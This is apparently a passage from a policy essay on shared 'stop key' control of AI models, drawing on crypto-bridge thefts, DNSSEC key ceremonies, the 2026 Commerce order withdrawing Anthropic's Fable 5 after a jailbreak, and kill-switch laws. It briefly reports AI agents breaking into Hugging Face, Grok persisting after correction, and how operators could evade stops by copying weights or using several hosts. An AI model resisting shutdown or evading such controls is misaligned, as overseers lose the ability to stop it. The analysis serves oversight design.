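If nine different organisations had each held one validator, and each had a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least five were compromised would have been about 0.09%. Sky Mavis's control of four validators raised that chance to 4.1%, and the forgotten permission raised it to 10%, the same as if Sky Mavis had held the only key.

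Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the chain. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. This made theft much harder, but it also meant that any two absent or unwilling validators could block every withdrawal. Sky Mavis also replaced its own validators and began adding others. There were 11 by the time of the post-mortem, and the company aimed for 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long term.

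Ronin said the root cause was its small number of validators. Shared control of the validators looks like a better explanation, since nine validators run by nine separate organisations would have been far harder to capture. Adding validators helps only if other organisations run them.

The theft also went unnoticed for six days. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and learned of the loss when a user complained of being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The redesigned bridge was to require human involvement in withdrawals of that size.

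### Two custodians under one government

The same correction applies to the five custodians of an AI model. Suppose one government controls two of them, its own regulator and a hosting company it can compel. The government has a 10% chance of being corrupted, and if it is, both custodians are too. The other three are still independent, each with a 10% chance of being corrupted.

If the government is corrupted, it needs only one more custodian, and the chance that at least one of the other three is corrupted is 27.1%. If it is honest, all three of the others would have to be corrupted, which has a probability of 0.1%. The total probability is 0.1 × 0.271 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 2.8%, for both wrongful and blocked stops. That is more than three times the 0.86% for five independent custodians. If the government can also compel the developer, it controls a quorum alone and the chance rises to 10%,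 the same as with a single custodian.

Raising the threshold, as Ronin did, makes a wrongful stop less likely but a justified one easier to block. If four of the five custodians must vote for a stop, the chance of a wrongful stop falls to 0.28%, but the government's two refusals are enough to block a justified stop, and the chance of a blocked stop is 12.5%.

All of these figures rest on the assumption that the government is no more likely to be corrupted than anyone else. If the government is the operator that refuses to stop, its two votes are already lost, and it has a 27% chance of being able to block the stop under the three-of-five rule.

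Custodians can also be absent for a shared reason. If two of the five rely on the same network and lose it on the same days, the daily licence in the earlier example lapses about ten times a year instead of three.

### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether in a wallet that needed at least three signatures for any transfer. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what they took to be a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) quotes Bybit's cofounder Ben Zhou, who wrote that all the signers saw the correct address on their screens. But the instruction they signed changed the program controlling the wallet, and the attackers then took all the ether in it.

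The screens came from the outside company behind Safe{Wallet}, the platform Bybit used to collect its signatures, and the attackers had deceived one of that company's developers (Wilson Center, *The Bybit Heist*). The altered web page showed false information only to Bybit's signers and worked normally for everyone else (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*).

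The signers had a second chance to notice, because each used a separate hardware device to sign. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. This was careless, but Rivas and colleagues point out that the data on such devices is hard for people to read, and that Bybit had deliberately approved a similar-looking transaction in January. Even a careful signer might have mistaken the false transaction for another of the same kind.

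The three signatures were real and none of the signers was corrupt, but their judgements were not independent because they all got their information from the same page. A higher threshold would probably not have helped, since another signer would have looked at that page too.

Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) announced new security audits and stronger wallet protections. Safe{Wallet} added checks that a signature matches the transaction it accompanies. Rivas and colleagues suggest two further measures that would suit custodians of an AI model: a separate service that compares each request with a fixed policy before it takes effect, and a simpler wallet that can only make ordinary transfers, so that signers cannot approve anything else by mistake. A stop key could be limited in the same way. If the chips accept only a renewal licence with a fixed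 format and a one-day limit, nobody can trick the custodians into signing a permanent exemption.

### The root key of the domain name system

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers detect forged answers, and trust in those signatures depends on one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its affiliate PTI, which runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

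IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outsiders, called crypto officers, to present their credentials to activate the device that holds the key. A five-of-seven threshold protects the key that encrypts the backups. The holders must come from separate organisations, and none may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Those with a recovery share must prove once a year that they still have it, a check that might have saved the cryptographers' election. The policy publishes the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, so the protection comes from who holds the credentials and from the safes and guarded rooms around the device.

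Every three months the officers meet at one of two sites in the United States for a public ceremony, where they use the root key to produce signatures for the following quarter. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would run out and DNSSEC checks would fail around the world.

The system had two emergencies in early 2020. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony, a safe would not open even though the combination was right. Drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days, according to *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Davies, 2020), and the ceremony went ahead late. The pandemic then stopped the officers from travelling to the next ceremony, which ICANN had scheduled for 23 April.

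ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranks four options:

- Hold the ceremony as planned.
- Hold it with only the officers who lived in the United States. The Virginia site had exactly three, so one illness would have prevented it.
- Hold it with staff in Los Angeles and no officers in the room.
- Stop signing the root zone and ask network operators everywhere to switch off their DNSSEC checks, at a high risk of widespread outages.

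During the COVID-19 pandemic, ICANN held a key signing ceremony with seven people on site while the officers followed by video. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, it streamed the event and produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

This is the best record of any group considered so far, but the officers kept the system running by giving up some of their independence. Four of them transferred their credentials to IANA staff, and three were enough to activate the key. Each credential was held by a different employee, but all of them worked for ICANN, so the organisation that the officers were meant to restrain had a quorum for a time. ICANN's board recognised that a staff-only ceremony could weaken trust, and relied on an outside auditor and the live video to limit that effect.

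This was surely the right choice for the domain name system, where ICANN and everyone else wanted the signatures to continue. With an AI model, the same emergency procedure would let a corrupted operator license itself by citing a pandemic or a war to collect three custodians' credentials. If the custodians had already signed nine months of licences in advance, the operator would have little need for their credentials during that time.

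The episode also makes it doubtful that custodians would let an important licence lapse. ICANN's board warned of "widespread DNS resolution failure globally" in July 2020 if nobody signed, and people found a way to sign. If hospitals and banks depended on an AI model, its custodians would face similar pressure at every renewal, even when they had good reason to refuse.

### Committees that wear out

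A group can also gradually lose its ability to act. For their master's thesis at Lund University, *Publicly Auditable Privacy Revocation in Practice*, Nilsson and Kron (2021) built a working version of PAPR, a system in which an authority needs help from a committee of other users to reveal someone's identity. They varied the system's settings and measured the computing load on users, the delay before a revocation succeeds, and how many revocations can occur before they cause later ones to fail. The settings strongly affected both the delay and the failures.

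Earlier revocations can plausibly have this effect because the committee members are themselves users. If users who have lost their anonymity stop responding, they leave gaps in other people's committees. With committees of five that need three members to act, 0.86% of committees can no longer act when a tenth of all users have stopped responding, rising to 16% when three tenths have.

Custodians of an AI model would be organisations chosen by name, so one model's shutdown would not remove another model's custodians in this way. But custodians could still be lost if an evaluator ran out of money or a government abolished a regulator. Somebody has to replace them while a quorum still exists, and a yearly check like IANA's would show when replacements were becoming urgent.

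The delay depends on the slowest custodian whose vote is needed. Suppose five custodians would take 1, 2, 6, 20 and 48 hours to reach a decision. A three-of-five vote then takes 6 hours, a four-of-five vote takes 20, and a unanimous vote takes 48.

### Who could judge an AI model

The root key's officers have an easier job than custodians of an AI model would have. In *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA expects them to attend one or two ceremonies a year, help activate the device, watch, and attest that everyone followed the procedure. They don't have to judge whether the next quarter's signatures should be issued. IANA can therefore choose people with no connection to the organisations involved. Its *Trusted Community Representatives* lists officers from countries including Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic and the United States.

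Custodians of an AI model would have to decide whether it was dangerous, and the operator would hold most of the evidence. IANA's rule against affiliation, applied strictly, would exclude the developer whenever it was also the operator, and perhaps a hosting company that earned much of its revenue from the operator. The remaining candidates would be more independent but would know less about the model.

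One compromise would be to give a share to an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation whose staff work inside the operator's company and have much the same access to its models and records as employees.

An evaluator with this kind of access would be the best-informed outsider in the group. But unless a law required the access, the evaluator would have it only with the company's agreement. A company willing to let an evaluator publish warnings might still object to the evaluator holding a share of a stop key, or might give it less access if it did.

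The terms of access would also determine what the other custodians could learn. Suppose the company could redact the evaluator's reports before anyone else read them. It might have good reason to keep technical details from the public, since rivals could use them, but two regulators voting on the redacted version would have to either take the evaluator's word or abstain. If they took the evaluator's word, a three-of-five vote would depend on one organisation's judgement, much as Bybit's three signatures depended on one web page.

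The evaluator may also be misinformed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the operator has falsified its records so well that no honest custodian would see a reason to stop it. Even with five independent custodians, the chance that a stop is blocked rises from 0.86% to about 5.8%, and no choice of threshold can bring it below 5%.

Records can also be incomplete without anyone falsifying them. Sky Mavis did not track large withdrawals properly, so an outsider relying on its monitoring would have had no warning of the theft either. Similarly, if an AI company left some training runs unmonitored, its custodians would not know what happened in them.

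Better terms of access would make embedded evaluators more useful as custodians. The other custodians could receive the unredacted evidence in confidence. At least two evaluators could collect evidence separately, with overlapping scopes, so that one could catch what the operator hid from the other. Any right the operator had to delay the evaluators' reports could apply to publication but not to warnings sent to fellow custodians.

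### How fast they could decide

The emergency councils in decentralised finance contained attacks within 60 to 90 minutes, but they could see the money leaving on a public ledger. The response at Ronin took much longer because nobody was watching. The root key's custodians work more slowly still. IANA must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and Foley (2026) announced the August 2026 ceremony more than four months ahead, with the next day in reserve.

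Custodians of an AI model would need staff on call and a way to sign remotely. Even then, most of the delay would probably come before the vote. Investigators who first had to learn a company's systems might need weeks, which is far too slow for a model that can copy itself or break into other computers within hours. Evaluators already working inside the company could save much of that time if they can alert the other custodians without first negotiating what they may disclose.

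The voting rule determines whether the operator benefits from the remaining delay. When custodians must vote to stop the operator, it gains time by answering their questions slowly. Requiring a vote to renew its credentials gives it a reason to hurry, because custodians can refuse to sign until they have the answers.

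## Legal orders to stop a model, and the companies that host it

A government can stop a model without holding a share of any key if the operator obeys the law. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from all its customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the only person who signed the letter, and no group of custodians had voted.

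### How the models went offline and came back

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both were built on the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for cyber-defence work.

On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade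 Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details.

Fable was still online when the 90 minutes ran out. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

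Reopening took nearly three weeks. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

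Anthropic set out its objections on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter had not explained the security concern, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It added that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this kind, companies could hardly release new ones. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

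The administration's account is quite different. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak made a cyber-weapon usable. Anthropic later tested the exploit on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. The tests are the most specific public evidence, but Anthropic ran them itself, and the government has not published its own. Outsiders still cannot be sure whether the stop was justified.

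### What one signature could do

The order worked despite its doubtful legal basis because Anthropic obeyed first and argued afterwards, as most companies would. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to every foreign national. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The main difficulty, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the weights or the source code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has released its technology to that person. On 23 June a customer with employees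 in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree to the letter to Anthropic, either, so in the terms used for custodians the threshold was one-of-one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review ordinary export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through such a review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

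The episode shows that a single authority can stop an operator that complies, but Anthropic carried out the stop itself, so we don't know what would happen if an operator refused. The closest thing to a test was the phone call that afternoon. Anthropic did not obey it, perhaps because it did not think it had to, and the model kept running until a binding order came. If Anthropic had ignored that order too, the government would have had to go to court or find someone else who could cut the model off.

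The order was also narrower than its effect. It covered only foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept running both models inside the company, and the weights stayed where they were. An operator that wanted a dangerous model for its own research could have lost its customers but kept using the model while complying fully with the order.

Courts have some experience with defendants that control how an order takes effect. *The Law of Stop* cites Apple, which a court ordered to let app developers link to outside payment options. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them, restricted where they could appear, and added a warning screen that the judge found was designed to put users off. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld that finding. The case has since gone to the Supreme Court. An order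 to delete a model is harder to police. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, destroy the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures, and the proof that it had done so was the company's own sworn statement.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would apply to developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue. The bill's text has the Secretary of Homeland Security update each year the definitions of the companies and technologies it covers, so the official who gives the orders would also have a large say in who must obey them.

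According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would require covered developers to report incidents and to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown, but would require the Secretary to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence first. Those two officials would have no vote, so they could not block an order, or stop the model if the Secretary did not want to act. A corrupted or timid Secretary acting alone could therefore cause a wrongful shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

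The Secretary could act only after a covered incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) gives loss of control over a model and unintended conduct that causes harm above a set level as examples. According to Anthropic, nobody had done any harm with the Fable jailbreak, so the Act would probably not have authorised that stop, and Commerce would still have needed its export rules. The break-in at Hugging Face looks much more like a covered incident, but Hugging Face's security team ended it four days before OpenAI traced it to its agents. A shutdown order would have come too late to prevent the break-in, though it might have kept the agents from trying again.

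An operator that thought an order wrongful could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the model would stay off in the meantime. The operator could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for switching the model back on. This is a serious gap, given how much of the Fable dispute was about what Anthropic had to do to reopen. The bill does require developers to preserve the weights and the records of what the model was doing, so a mistaken stop would be reversible.

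Under the Act, orders would go to the developer, not to the companies that supply it with computing power. If the developer's leadership is corrupted, the order would go to the people who are refusing to stop. The Act would also be hard to apply to a deployment like the Department of War's, where Anthropic has handed over a model it cannot shut down.

As of October 2026 the bill had a single cosponsor, was with a House subcommittee, and had not become law.

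### Who decides under other laws

An earlier American proposal, California's S.B. 1047, would have left the decision to shut down a model with its developer. Developers would have had to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled, and to state in advance the conditions under which they would do so. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

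Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (one used for purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring) to build it so that a human overseer can halt it "in a safe state". The organisation using the system chooses the overseer, and no public authority may use this stop button. If the organisation is corrupted, the power to stop the system under Article 14 therefore lies with someone who works for it.

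Under other articles, an organisation that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its own use and tell the provider and the authorities. National authorities can order a system off the market. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal warning about a model but cannot issue orders.

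| Law or proposal | Who decides | What they can stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Secretary of Commerce | Foreign nationals' access to named models | Used in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two officials | A large developer's model | Not enacted |
| California S.B. 1047 | The developer | Its model, training and derivatives | Vetoed |
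| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An overseer whom the user organisation appoints | One high-risk system | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The availability of a general-purpose model | Enacted |
| Korea's informatization law | Head of any central government agency | A service that threatens imminent harm to life or body | Enacted |
| Vietnam's AI law | The responsible state agency | A system, after a serious incident | Enacted |

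None of these requires several independent parties to agree. Korea's law comes closest to a threshold scheme, with a threshold of one. The head of any central agency can demand an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This makes it less likely that a shutdown will be blocked, but it also makes a wrongful shutdown easier. Each agency might also wait for another to act, like the passengers who walked past the escalator button.

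In Europe, stopping a system can require several parties, though nobody planned it that way, because each organisation that uses the system decides for itself and can suspend only its own use. If 20 companies use the same system, 19 can stop while the twentieth carries on. Their duties to one another are to notify, with deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

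### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* compares forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these apply to a system that is already running, and the other four apply to a service, a licence or an information flow. The frontier policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit the companies in some circumstances to delay or halt development or hold back a release, but don't cover halting a model already in use. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the largest American developers signed in September 2026, doesn't mention halting a system either.

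Perez's analysis covers 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop the coding rules and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately code the remaining 1,400. The analysis excludes 187 of those because AI was incidental to them. For each of the rest, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it.

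Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80%. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations such as the developer, 58 came from government agencies and 41 from courts. Platforms and cloud providers cut the system off in 34 cases. A technical cut-off inside the system, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a system that somebody stopped before it did any harm is less likely to appear there. The rules also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. The two models that coded the cases agreed on the kind of stop in 80% of them, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand. When he checked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models agreed,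 he changed the coding of five.

He found that the missing element was usually legal. Of 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent, he counted 506 as lacking legal authority and 126 as lacking the technology. This split needs particular care because the rules classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, and a reader could reasonably class many of them as technical.

For autonomous systems the balance reversed, with 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. This seems to be only weak support for putting effort into chips and encrypted weights before statutes, because 15 of the 30 gaps involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, which is too few to show much about a frontier model in a data centre. Only two incidents in the whole set involved a system that resisted being stopped. A driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and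 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither company was determined to carry on, so the record provides almost no evidence about corrupted operators.

### One official or several custodians

The usual argument for giving the power to one person is speed. Commerce took about a day to stop Fable, from Amazon's first call on Thursday evening to the loss of access on Friday night, less than five hours after the letter. Officials spent much of the time before the letter finding out what the problem was and trying to persuade Anthropic. A quorum would have had to do the same work. If three custodians could then have voted within an hour or two, as the emergency councils in decentralised finance do, the stop would have come only slightly later. A single official would have been far quicker if the custodians had first needed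 a week to agree on the facts.

Suppose this stop had required three votes from five custodians: Anthropic, Amazon as its host, an independent evaluator, the US government and a foreign regulator. Anthropic would have voted no. The government would have voted yes, and Amazon, which had raised the alarm, might have joined it. Either the evaluator or the foreign regulator could then have supplied the third vote. Both would have had reason to try the same vulnerabilities on other models first, as Anthropic did. If they had got the same results as Anthropic, they would probably have refused, or agreed only to a short pause while Anthropic fixed the safeguard.

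A single official's power is also easier to abuse. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order and had not taken the matter seriously, and attributes the shutdown partly to personality clashes. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Earlier in the year, the Department of War had punished Anthropic in ways a court found to be unlawful retaliation. None of this proves that Lutnick acted from spite, and an official with a real concern might have signed the same letter. But with a threshold of one, Lutnick did not have to convince anyone else that the concern was real.

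The power has effects even when nobody uses it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners because the government asked it to. The executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release, and stated that it authorised no compulsory licensing. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime". Five custodians would find it harder to make such a threat, because a company could doubt that three of them would carry it out.

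The single official is easier to hold accountable because everyone knows who signed the letter. Within two weeks a customer had sued, and within five weeks a congressional committee was questioning the head of the responsible bureau. If three of five custodians had stopped the model with a threshold signature, an outsider could not have told which three had signed. Two might have been private companies, and the third a foreign agency that American courts have no authority over. Separate signatures and published reasons would solve part of this problem, but each custodian could still blame the other two.

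The advantage depends on the public finding out, though. Letters of this type are private, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and the text became public only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches while leaving it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Without a standard for when a stop is justified, it is hard to show that an official decided wrongly. The same would be true of a quorum, so splitting the power does not remove the need for a legal standard.

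A better arrangement would use both. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a statutory agency whose restrictions would need an independently validated finding and would lapse if it missed its deadlines. With custodians, one official could similarly order a stop at once, but it would end after, say, 72 hours unless three of the five signed an extension. Fable would then have come back on the Monday evening unless two others had agreed with the government. Stops would still start as fast as they do now, and the custodians would have three days to examine the evidence with the model already off. A wrongful stop by one official would last three days at most, provided the official could not issue a new order on the fourth.

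### What a hosting company can cut off

All of these orders go to the operator. If the operator ignores them, the most promising recipient for the next order is the company that owns the machines. A hosting company can close the operator's account, shut down its servers, disconnect them from the network and refuse to start them again. It can do this without the operator's cooperation or new chips. If it also runs the key service for encrypted weights, it can withhold the key.

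Existing law largely overlooks the companies that host AI models. None of the forty instruments that Perez examined covers the servers a model runs on, the chips or the electricity supply. The Chip Security Act would not require an off-switch. S.B. 1047 would have required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut them down in some circumstances. Perez proposes emergency legislation that would let the responsible agency order hosting companies to cut off a specified activity when serious harm is imminent. The agency would have to give reasons for each order and spare other customers as far as possible, and the order would expire soon unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

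Without such a law, stopping a model depends on the hosting company's goodwill. When the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone" to do anything, because they would have quit. The members all wanted to stop the worm, and none of them was earning money from it. A hosting company, by contrast, earns a great deal from a frontier AI developer, and could be sued for breach of contract if it cut the developer off without a legal duty to do so.

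A host may have other interests too. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power, owns part of it and reported its jailbreak to the government. If a host votes as a custodian and also carries out the decision, its reliability matters more than the threshold. Suppose each of the five custodians has a 10% chance of being corrupted, and only the hosting company can switch the model off. A corrupted host could then block the stop alone, so the chance of a blocked stop is about 10.3%, compared with 0.86% if any valid vote took effect automatically. A court that could compel the host, or an official who could enter the building, would lower that chance.

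Large operators also use more than one host. Anthropic offered Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own services. If a resisting operator had working copies of the weights with three hosting companies, all three would have to cut it off. If each independently had a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all three would comply is about 73%. The operator could keep running the model on any one host that was slow to act, friendly to the operator or based in a country that does not recognise the order. Custodians would therefore have to know everywhere the operator rents machines, and the order would have to reach every host at about the same time, before the operator could move its work.

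Hosts could check a renewal licence as well as obey an order. If the law required them to suspend any frontier model whose licence had expired, three custodians could stop a model by declining to sign its renewal, and nobody would have to find the right official outside office hours. Hosts would apply a general rule and would not have to judge whether a particular customer was dangerous. This looks like the most practical form of threshold control for operators that rent their machines, because it depends on statutes and contracts rather than on hardware that nobody has built. The penalty for breaking the law would have to outweigh the rent a host would lose by complying.

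### An operator that owns the building

An operator with its own data centre is its own hosting company, so the next supplier is the electricity company, which can cut power to the whole site. This is a much cruder way to stop a model, because it turns off everything else running there and may destroy records that investigators need. It also does nothing about messages, payments or copies the model has already sent elsewhere. The stop may not last long, since large data centres have backup generators and an operator that expected a confrontation could store fuel or build its own power plant. The network provider could cut the site's connections, which would keep the model from reaching customers and outside computers, but the model could still do research inside the building.

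After that, a court can only compel the company, by fining it, jailing its managers for contempt or sending officers to switch off the machines. This would probably work within days against a private company in a country with working courts, because a data centre is large and easy to find, and its many employees don't want to go to prison. However, the operator could copy the weights during those days. The custodians' signed decision would be useful in court as evidence that the stop was justified.

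Even that may fail if the operator is a government department. Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act had become law and the Department of War ran a dangerous model in its own building. The Secretary of Homeland Security could send an order to the developer, but the developer could not carry it out. The Secretary of Homeland Security would need the Secretary of War's cooperation to switch off the machines, and the president, who can dismiss them both, would settle any disagreement between them.
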